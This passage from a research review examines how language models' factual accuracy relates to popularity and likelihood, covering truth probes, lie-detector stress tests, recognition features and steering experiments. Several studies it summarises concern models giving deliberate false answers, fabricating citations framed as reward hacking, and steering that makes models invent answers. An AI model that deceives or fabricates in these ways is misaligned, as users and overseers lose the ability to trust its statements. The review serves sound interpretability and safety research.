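| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

GPT-5.4 covered more of the known facts about popular subjects than about obscure ones, but its statements about popular subjects were only slightly more reliable. On obscure subjects, it seems mainly to have left more out. DeepSeek V3.2 was noticeably less accurate about less popular subjects, so the pattern depends on the model. The measured precision may also be too low for obscure subjects, because a true statement counts against a model if the reference pages don't mention it.

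The models also differed when Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes". GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. These results concern the popularity of the subject, not of a competing falsehood, so they don't contradict the evidence on popular wrong answers. They show that little exposure to a subject need not lead to more errors per statement if a model can withhold claims.

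To hold back at the right times, a model must be able to tell what it knows. Li and Shi tested whether models could report this by asking them which of two names they recognised better. Each model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the full group of 36 models knew the names, but at about zero with its own record on names it demonstrably knew. Limiting the second comparison to known names tends to shrink the correlation, so the contrast may be overstated. Still, rankings from three developers' models agreed more closely with each other (0.90) than with the names' measured recognition. When asked what they recognise, models seem to report how famous a name is in general, though they almost never chose an invented name over one they knew.

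## Do truth probes read truth or likelihood?

A model's answers depend on both what it has stored and how its developers trained it to respond, so researchers also look for knowledge in its hidden states, usually with probes. Some probes separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But true statements tend to be more likely as text than false ones, so a probe that detected only likelihood could score nearly as well.

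### Training and scoring a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They ran 1,594 statements about cities through Llama 3.1 8B. Half were true, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and half were false. For each statement, they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.

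A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁(h₁ − μ₁) + w₂(h₂ − μ₂) + … + w₄₀₉₆(h₄₀₉₆ − μ₄₀₉₆)

p(true) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. The second formula turns the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, while the language model stays fixed. The trained w is the truth direction, because moving a hidden state along it raises p. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 1,116 of the statements and tested it on the other 478.

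Most studies score a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0. Since AUC depends only on the ranking, a probe can have an AUC of 1 even if it gives every statement a probability above one half.

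A high AUC could come from the probe rather than the model, because a classifier with thousands of weights can find accidental patterns. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked this by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. On statements about animals, probes on the randomised model had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The pattern the probes detect must therefore come from the model's training. But training also teaches a model which text is likely, so this check can't show whether the probes detect truth or likelihood.

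### How a likelihood probe can pass

The table shows how two hypothetical probes would do on three invented sets of 1,000 statements. One responds only to truth, and the other responds only to whether the model finds a statement likely.

| Test set | True, likely | True, unlikely | False, likely | False, unlikely | AUC of truth probe | AUC of likelihood probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
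| Balanced | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

In the ordinary set, most true statements are likely and most false ones are unlikely, so the likelihood probe looks like a good truth detector. In the balanced set, likelihood gives no information about truth. In the reversed set, the likelihood probe gets most pairs backwards. A real probe may respond to both truth and likelihood, so its score would drop on the balanced and reversed sets, but by less than the likelihood probe's.

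In some real test sets, the true answer is usually also the more likely one. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected honest answers to 1,486 questions and false answers that models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The honest answer had the higher likelihood in 83% of pairs on average, so likelihood alone would identify most of the lies.

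### Negated statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that a small neural network could use a language model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Later that year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that a linear probe was enough, and that a probe trained on one topic often worked on others. To test whether likelihood could explain these results, they also trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word, then applied them to true and false statements. These probes generally did worse than probes trained on true and false statements, especially where the true statements were not more likely than the false ones.

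Negation can make a false sentence more likely than a true one. "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so a model may give "The city of Paris is not in France" a higher probability than "The city of Paris is not in Australia", although only the second is true.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann challenged the early results by testing Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated versions of the training statements, and the probes failed. A probe that detects truth should not fail just because a sentence contains "not". The probes may therefore have succeeded on the original statements by detecting some other property that accompanied truth in that data set.

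Bao and colleagues replied that the problem was in the models. They trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. More capable models seem to represent truth more consistently. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level.

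Poulis and colleagues found that the result also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on ordinary city statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they scored the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well.

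The early probes behaved as if they checked whether a city and a country belonged together and ignored the word "not". That association is close to a familiarity signal, because it can come from how often the two names appear together. Poulis and colleagues also compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the non-reversing direction about 10%. Each explained about a third at layer 12, and the non-reversing direction dominated after that. Bao and colleagues took their hidden states for this model from layer 12, which may partly explain why their probes worked on only four topics.

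Another result is harder to attribute to familiar pairs of names. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and applied it to city statements at layer 25. Its AUC averaged 0.96 over three sets of statements, which were ordinary, negated, and joined in pairs by "and". Even if it was perfect on the other two sets, its AUC on negated statements must have been at least about 0.88. A direction learned from arithmetic therefore also worked on statements that are false when they contain the familiar pairing. This is indirect evidence that the probe does not track likelihood, because the researchers did not measure the statements' likelihoods.

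However, the direction changed in some settings. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before each city statement, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the original one. Probes also did poorly when the model had to count. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities were in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements that required counting over a list of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained some information about whether the count was right.

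### Setting truth against likelihood

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) built a dataset similar to the balanced one in the invented example. Azaria and Mitchell had made most of their false statements by swapping in a random wrong detail, as in "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model would assign a low probability to many of these false statements.

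To make more plausible falsehoods, Servedio and colleagues took each true statement and swapped in every alternative detail from the data set. They computed the model's perplexity on all the resulting sentences and kept a fact only if its true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model knew the fact. They then chose a false version with a perplexity no more than 10% above that of the true one. The model often assigned the false statements a higher likelihood than the true ones.

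They also tested statements the models wrote themselves. They asked each model the same quiz questions ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept the questions the model got right about half the time. The table gives the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe. Guessing would give 50%.

| Statements tested | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | OPT 6.7B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original true and false statements | 83% | 71% |
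| Matched for likelihood, probe trained on original statements | 74% | 65% |
| Matched for likelihood, probe trained on matched statements | 77% | 64% |
| The model's own answers, probe trained on such answers | 59% | 58% |

Matching for likelihood reduced accuracy by six to nine points but left it well above chance. Likelihood may not explain the whole drop, because plausible falsehoods are also harder to tell from the truth for someone with only a rough knowledge of the subject. Accuracy also varied widely by topic: for Llama, the probe trained on matched statements classified 93% correctly on cities but 63% on animals, a topic with only 116 statements.

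The probes' near-failure on the models' own answers may be partly due to how the questions were selected. A model that answers a question correctly half the time may be unsure which answer is right. If so, its hidden states may contain little for a probe to find. Servedio and colleagues assumed that such a model has some knowledge of the fact, but that knowledge may not be enough to identify the right answer.

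*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports an even sharper failure on a model's own output. A probe for Tülu 3 8B separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.947. On 4,587 citations that the model had produced, about half of them invented, the probe's AUC did not exceed 0.528 at any layer. The hidden states did contain a signal related to fabrication, and a probe trained on answers to other questions could find it. A citation is not a sentence that makes a claim, so a probe trained on such sentences may be the wrong tool for it.

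Von Klinski and colleagues went beyond matching the likelihoods of true and false answers and built a test set in which the false answers were more likely. They gave the model a quiz that awarded a point for each wrong answer, and they filled the earlier rounds mostly with wrong answers. The test questions then asked, for example, whether 11 is a prime number. Across the 100 test pairs, the model gave the false answer a typical probability of about 99.9% and the true one about 1%. A probe that tracked only likelihood would have an AUC of 0 on this set.

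The table shows the AUCs of six linear probes, which differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
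| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

None of these probes behaved like a pure likelihood probe, and those trained on the truth of statements mostly did well. The two trained on contrasting instructions did much worse in most cases. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe themselves and included training questions for which the wrong answer had more than 99% of the probability, so the probe could not rely on likelihood.

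A probe could have passed this test by detecting whether the model's reply matched the correct answer, which the prompt gave before each reply. The test also used the prompt to make false answers likely, whereas popular myths are likely because of the training data. A probe could therefore pass and still classify the claim that people use only 10% of their brains as true. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, for example, probes tended to classify false facts as true when training documents had implanted them in the model.

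*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on popular misconceptions. The researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to fifty questions, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay in that direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this method chose the right answer 72–81% of the time in five small models, compared with 29–40% for choosing the answer with the highest log-probability.

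The hidden states therefore contained information that the answers' likelihoods did not. But the probe worked only when its fifty training questions came from TruthfulQA. A direction learned from ordinary science questions did not work on the misconceptions, and in two of three models the directions for the two kinds of question were nearly at right angles. This is evidence against a general truth direction that would expose myths. The successful direction might also reflect the style of the correct answers, which often have to deny what the question suggests.

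### Unusual wording

If a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones depends on familiar wording, it should weaken when a statement keeps its meaning but becomes less like the training text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), using more than 2,000 probes on ten models. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or reordered their words to sound like the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have."

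They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each reworded set was. For one family of models with public training data, they confirmed that statements with lower perplexity contained word sequences more frequent in that data. They also trained new probes on each reworded set, so a low score can't be due to a probe failing to transfer from normal sentences to odd ones.

On the original simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 with all three methods: a linear probe, a small neural network, and asking the model whether the statement was true. AUC fell for all three as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for asking the model. With the neural-network probe, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest slope (−1.53) and Gemma 3 4B the shallowest (−0.07). The decline was much the same on questions that the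 model normally answered correctly.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. But some changes may have made the statements unreadable. If typos made "lithium" unrecognisable, a chemist could not judge the sentence either, and we would learn nothing about how the chemist's knowledge is stored.

Comparing kinds of rewording helps a little with this question. Yoda's word order keeps the words the same, and it lowered AUC in line with the rise in perplexity. This supports the idea that the probes depend on familiar phrasing, although a program made the changes and may have garbled some sentences. Translation lowered AUC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity, so unfamiliar wording, at least as perplexity measures it, can't explain that drop. Translation errors might explain it, or the model may retrieve facts less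 readily in French and Spanish. Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages, because a model splits their words into different numbers of tokens.

A direct test would be to ask the model to restore each odd statement to normal English, then score the probe only on the statements it restored correctly. If AUC still fell, the model would have understood the sentence but failed to connect it with the fact. Haller and colleagues did not report such a test. Their results show that a model's access to a fact depends on how the statement is presented, but not that the knowledge itself is tied to familiar phrasing.

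The drop in AUC also didn't simply depend on how familiar a topic was. Statements about American history had low perplexity, yet AUC fell sharply when their wording changed, while statements about electrical engineering had higher perplexity and a smaller drop. The design can't show whether a probe reads truth or likelihood, because rewording makes both true and false statements less likely, whereas a likelihood probe depends on the difference between them.

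### Invented words and fictional places

A statement may also be unfamiliar to a model because of what it mentions. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. Some used invented words, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Others came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean.

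Dies and colleagues trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one of the two kinds as "true", retrained the probe, and counted how many of its classifications changed. As a control, they repeated this with random numbers in place of hidden states. The table combines results from sixteen models.

| Relabelled as true | City locations | Medical uses of drugs | Word definitions |
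|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with invented words | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fictional statements | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random numbers | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The counts published with the 8.2% figure give 9.0%. These percentages, including the 40.6%, measure changes in the probe's verdicts after researchers altered its labels. The language models stayed the same throughout.

The explanation is largely geometric. Fictional statements formed a separate cluster far from the factual ones, so a probe could move them to the "true" side while reclassifying few other statements. Statements with invented words lay close to both true and false statements, so a boundary that put them on the "true" side also had to reclassify some factual statements. Among word definitions, most of the changes were true statements that the probe no longer classified as true.

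Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since the models had probably read about Bikini Bottom but never about Norminsk. But the two kinds of statement also differed in other ways. In word definitions, where the gap was widest, the fictional statements had the most distinctive spelling patterns. There were also more statements with invented words (3,500) than fictional ones (2,448), so relabelling them changed more of the training data. The medical statements, with 1,000 invented and 804 fictional, make a fairer comparison, and the invented ones still caused about nine times as many changes.

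This is reasonable evidence that a truth probe's boundary is least stable near statements that look factual but mention only things unfamiliar to the model. It doesn't show that the probe reads likelihood, because Dies and colleagues didn't compare the statements' likelihoods.

### What hidden states add to a model's answers

Even a probe that reads truth is useful only if it provides information that the model's answers don't. Early studies suggested that it would. Servedio and colleagues confirmed that a model's answers about whether Azaria and Mitchell's statements were true were at most 56% accurate on average, compared with 83% for the best probe. But the models in those studies were small and bad at following instructions.

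*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model had to judge whether statements agreed with a premise. The model said "yes" every time, so it was right on exactly half of 1,200 balanced trials. A probe was right on 89.8% of the same trials, with an AUC of 0.964.

Likelihood doesn't explain this probe's success. When the wrong statement used the same words as the right one with the roles swapped, a probe given the statement without its premise had an AUC of only 0.592, while the full probe reached 0.915. However, the small model's output scores were also more informative than its answers. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the statements almost as well as the probe did, with an AUC only 0.076 lower. The model's main problem was a misplaced threshold between the two answers, and recalibration alone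 raised its accuracy to 81%. In larger models, the probe's advantage in AUC shrank to about 0.01.

Other comparisons favour outputs over probes. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared ways to predict when a model would fail to answer a question correctly. The probability that a model gave to its own answer being correct had an AUC of 0.72–0.84, compared with 0.58–0.72 for a probe. The average failure rate of five other models on the same question was a better predictor than either, with an AUC of 0.86–0.93. A probe may therefore mainly detect that a question is hard for models in general, rather than what a particular model knows. Similarly, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the question did, and slightly worse for obscure questions.

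Probes look better when compared with a model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a reasoning model that could report 90% confidence in a wrong answer, while a probe's estimates were well calibrated. But some of the probe's advantage may come only from correcting general overconfidence, which Ni and colleagues did without using hidden states.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the added information directly. They built the best error detector they could without hidden states. It used the wording of the question and answer, the probabilities of the tokens, the agreement between repeated answers and the model's stated confidence. They then added a probe's score and calculated the gain:

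gain = AUC(outputs and hidden states) − AUC(outputs alone)

Two models were tested on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, the model had to give the catalogue code for a described attack technique or software weakness. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Gain for Qwen2.5 7B | Gain for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a catalogue code | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | 0.029 | 0.060 |

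All four gains were statistically reliable, but only the largest was clearly above 0.02. That gain fell to 0.039 when the detector without hidden states could also use the full text of Llama's response. On their own, the probes did better in the open-ended task than in multiple choice, but they added less in the open-ended task because the outputs already contained nearly all the same information.

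The open-ended task left little room for improvement because the codes alone identified Qwen's errors with an AUC of 0.98. The score was this high partly because Li and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if it contained a code that didn't exist. They accepted a real code even if it was for the wrong weakness. The multiple-choice result is therefore the better guide to whether hidden states help detect factual errors. These figures also don't reflect that a probe needs only one answer from the model, while checking agreement requires several.

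## Recognition and recall signals inside the network

Truth probes test whether a model's hidden states separate true statements from false ones. Researchers have also searched hidden states for signs that a model recognises a name, that it is retrieving a fact about that name, or that its answer came from memory rather than from the prompt. These signs can be compared, in that order, with familiarity, recollection and source monitoring in people.

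### Directions for known and unknown names

A hidden state combines many pieces of information, and it is often hard to say what any single number in it means. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

hidden state ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that direction in this hidden state, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for every a that is not zero, so the autoencoder learns to describe each hidden state with only a few active directions. Researchers call these directions features, and can often work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

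Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders to look for features that respond to names a model recognises. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did.

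The best features worked for all four kinds of name and came from the middle layers. One became active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers tested what these features cause by steering the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its hidden state while it runs. They asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent answers. The model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but made up an answer when steered. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

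The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. So pretraining had already produced the recognition signal, and later training seems to have connected it to refusals. The signal may also affect recall. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, carry facts about a name to the position where the model produces its answer. Steering with the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about it.

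However, the added directions were about twice as large as the hidden state itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, argue that such a large push could activate pathways that the model does not ordinarily use. They reproduced the steering effect, then tried a gentler test. They took a feature's value from a question about an unknown name, copied it into a matching question about a known name, and measured how far the model moved towards declining to answer:

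share transferred = (refusal rate after copying − refusal rate before) ÷ (refusal rate for unknown names − refusal rate for known names)

Suppose a model refuses 10% of questions about known names and 60% of those about unknown names. If copying the feature's value raises the 10% to 12%, it has transferred 2 points of the 50-point difference, or 0.04. With real data, both published features transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The test could detect an effect, because a separately fitted refusal direction did change behaviour at natural values.

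Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value into another question had a strong effect, but removing it had little. In Gemma the reverse was true. Removal may have a weak effect because several parts of a network carry the same information, so the others can make up for a missing one. The published features are therefore good indicators of recognition, but they are probably not the main mechanism that determines whether the model answers.

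Recognition can also be a matter of degree. For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) collected the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities of varying popularity, along with 240 invented names. Probes distinguished real names from invented ones in all four model families tested. In models with extensive training on Polish text, the probe's score also rose with a name's Wikipedia page views, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In the other models, the correlations were at most 0.11.

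Two of the Polish models started out as general models, so they can be compared before and after the Polish training. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This is better evidence that exposure produces the signal than a correlation across unrelated models would be, although developers may have changed other things too.

Steering Gemma-4-12B one way along a familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering it the other way lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Like the earlier steering results, this shows that the direction can control refusals, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

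### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how recognition and refusal might interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the refusal. Claude answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

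The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. The steps seem to have been as follows:

1. Karpathy's name activated some of the "known" features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's did.
2. These features suppressed the ones for unknown names and for being unable to answer.
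3. With the refusal suppressed, Claude produced a plausible guess, a famous paper from Karpathy's field.

When the researchers suppressed the "known" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually refused to answer. It also refused when they asked about a less famous author. Anthropic describes such errors as cases in which Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. In this example, though, Claude evidently had information about Karpathy's field but lacked the fact needed to answer the question.

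This is among the clearest examples of familiarity leading a model into error. Claude treated a familiar subject as a sign that it could answer, much as people's feeling of knowing can depend on how familiar a question's terms are. The error differs from the illusory truth effect, in which people come to accept a false claim because they have seen it before.

The explanation is also incomplete. The researchers often had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get an effect. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

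Other work confirms that recognising a name does not alone determine whether a model answers. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about invented subjects, so the right response was always to refuse. It compared 15 relations, or kinds of fact. Some relations are nearly linear, which means that one fixed calculation turns the hidden state for almost any subject into the hidden state for its answer. Models tended to make up more answers for more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This may be because the calculation gives a result even when the model has no information about the subject.

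A model can also contain a signal that a name is fake without that signal causing it to refuse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated real names from fake ones such as "Norlandia". The direction made the words that begin a refusal less likely, and so made the model more likely to invent an answer.

### Is refusal really the default?

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports different results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model. The study used 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. They covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ended. An obscure question might be who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony.

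Qwen got 102 of the 153 obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about recent events, and nearly all opened with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff. This suggests that Qwen tries to answer unless something in the question, such as a recent year, triggers a refusal.

A probe of the hidden state was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best question-only predictor at predicting whether Qwen would refuse or give a wrong answer. For Gemma 2 2B, the advantage was 16.3 points. The hidden state therefore contained information about the coming refusal that the wording of the question did not provide.

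The study then steered Qwen along a refusal direction, using 30 questions from each group. The table shows the results of pushing the hidden state away from refusal by 0.3 times its typical size and towards refusal by 0.9 times. Pushes of similar size in random directions had little effect.

| Original response | What the study measured | Pushed away from refusal | No push | Pushed towards refusal |
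|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Became a refusal | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Became a wrong answer | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Stayed correct | 100% | 100% | 57% |

When refusals were suppressed, Qwen mostly gave wrong answers, so it had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly. Pushing its hidden state along the direction towards refusal made 97% of the wrong answers begin with refusal wording, but most of them still went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, led to about as many full refusals. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins more than whether the model can recall the fact.

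The study also searched 32,768 autoencoder features for one that marks invented answers and found none. This fits the idea that invented answers come from the ordinary answering process when the fact is missing. But the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so it could have missed such a feature.

These results support the claim that models have a separate signal for refusing, but they revise the claim that refusal is the default. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, which the study describes as closer to the pattern in Claude and Gemma. The default may therefore depend on how developers train a model after pretraining.

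Nearly every question about recent events included a year, so Llama's high refusal rate could be a response to the year rather than to an unfamiliar subject. The questions also weren't designed to vary how familiar a name was, so they can't show whether familiar names suppress refusals in Qwen.

### Errors that look like recall

A model may produce a wrong answer because it has no relevant information, or because it has learned a strong but misleading association. For example, it may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because the names Obama and Chicago often appear near each other. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether these two kinds of error look different inside a model.

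They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to later parts of the prompt, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They used it to sort the answers into three groups:

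| Group | Definition | Answers from LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Factual associations | Correct answers | 3,506 |
| Associated hallucinations | Wrong answers that changed more than the average correct answer | 1,406 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | All other wrong answers | 7,381 |

The researchers then corrupted the hidden states at the person's name, blocked attention from the name to the end of the prompt, and corrupted the hidden states at the end. At each layer, they measured how much each disruption changed the predictions. Associated errors responded much like correct answers, while unassociated errors depended far less on the name.

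The result of the attention test was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers had used blocked attention to define the groups. The other two tests and the geometry of the hidden states are better evidence. At layer 25, hidden states for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means that they point the same way. The average was also about 0.2 for associated errors, but about 0.5 for unassociated errors. The hidden states for unassociated errors contained little information about the person, so they probably reflected mainly the wording that the prompts shared.

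Cheang and colleagues also calculated silhouette scores, which approach 1 when two groups form separate clusters and are near 0 when they overlap. The score for correct answers and unassociated errors was 0.40 in LLaMA and 0.33 in Mistral, while the score for correct answers and associated errors was almost exactly zero in both models.

This overlap makes associated errors hard to detect. The table gives the AUC of five detectors for LLaMA, where 0.5 is chance.

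| What the detector used | Associated errors against correct answers | Unassociated errors against correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A detector that works well on a mixture of errors may therefore miss those that come from familiar associations. Refusal training had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it made unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those with associated errors. It refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like knowledge.

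Greater exposure to popular people made the model much more accurate about them, but it also made a larger share of its errors look like recall. For the least-viewed people, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed people, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so most errors were still unassociated.

Strong dependence on a name can still be evidence that an answer is right. If half of LLaMA's correct answers changed more than the average correct answer when the researchers blocked attention, about 55% of all answers above that average would be correct, compared with about 19% of those below it. The exact share of correct answers above the average isn't known, but the example shows how a recall signal can be useful even though it can't identify the errors that are also above the average.

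The researchers measured how much an answer depended on a name, not how often the two had appeared together, so the experiment does not show that each false answer appeared in LLaMA's training data. They also did not test popular myths. If myths behave like associated errors, however, a model that repeats one would show the usual signs of recalling a fact. Its internal signals for the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, for example, might look no different from those for a correct answer.

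The hidden states contained some information about associated errors, since the best detector scored 0.69 in LLaMA and 0.63 in Mistral. That detector used only the last layer, and middle layers might contain more. Truth probes are also usually applied to finished statements, which may let a model check a claim in a way it doesn't while producing one. The results of Cheang and colleagues are therefore a strong reason to be cautious about detectors that track recall, but they don't prove that hidden states contain no separate signal for truth.

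### Answers from memory and answers from the prompt

A language model's answer can come from the prompt or from its training data. Claims from these two sources may be unreliable for different reasons, so it would help to know which source an answer came from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to distinguish the two sources in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

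Researchers trained a probe to detect whether a model was recalling a name from memory or reading it in a passage, using hidden states recorded as the model answered. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether each model could supply a name in the passage without reading it. They removed the names the model could supply, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to read them.

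The best probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 out of 1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over both sources. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.67, so the answer was only partly predictable from the wording. Without retraining, a linear probe was also right 92% to nearly 100% of the time on two other sets of questions.

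The questions in one set came with a passage that contained the answer, and those in the other came with no passage, so a probe could have told the sets apart just by detecting a passage. Brink and colleagues ruled this out by pairing facts that a model knew with irrelevant passages. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory.

It did worse, scoring 0.72, when an irrelevant passage contained the exact words of the answer. Some of these apparent errors may have been correct, because the model could have copied the words from the passage.

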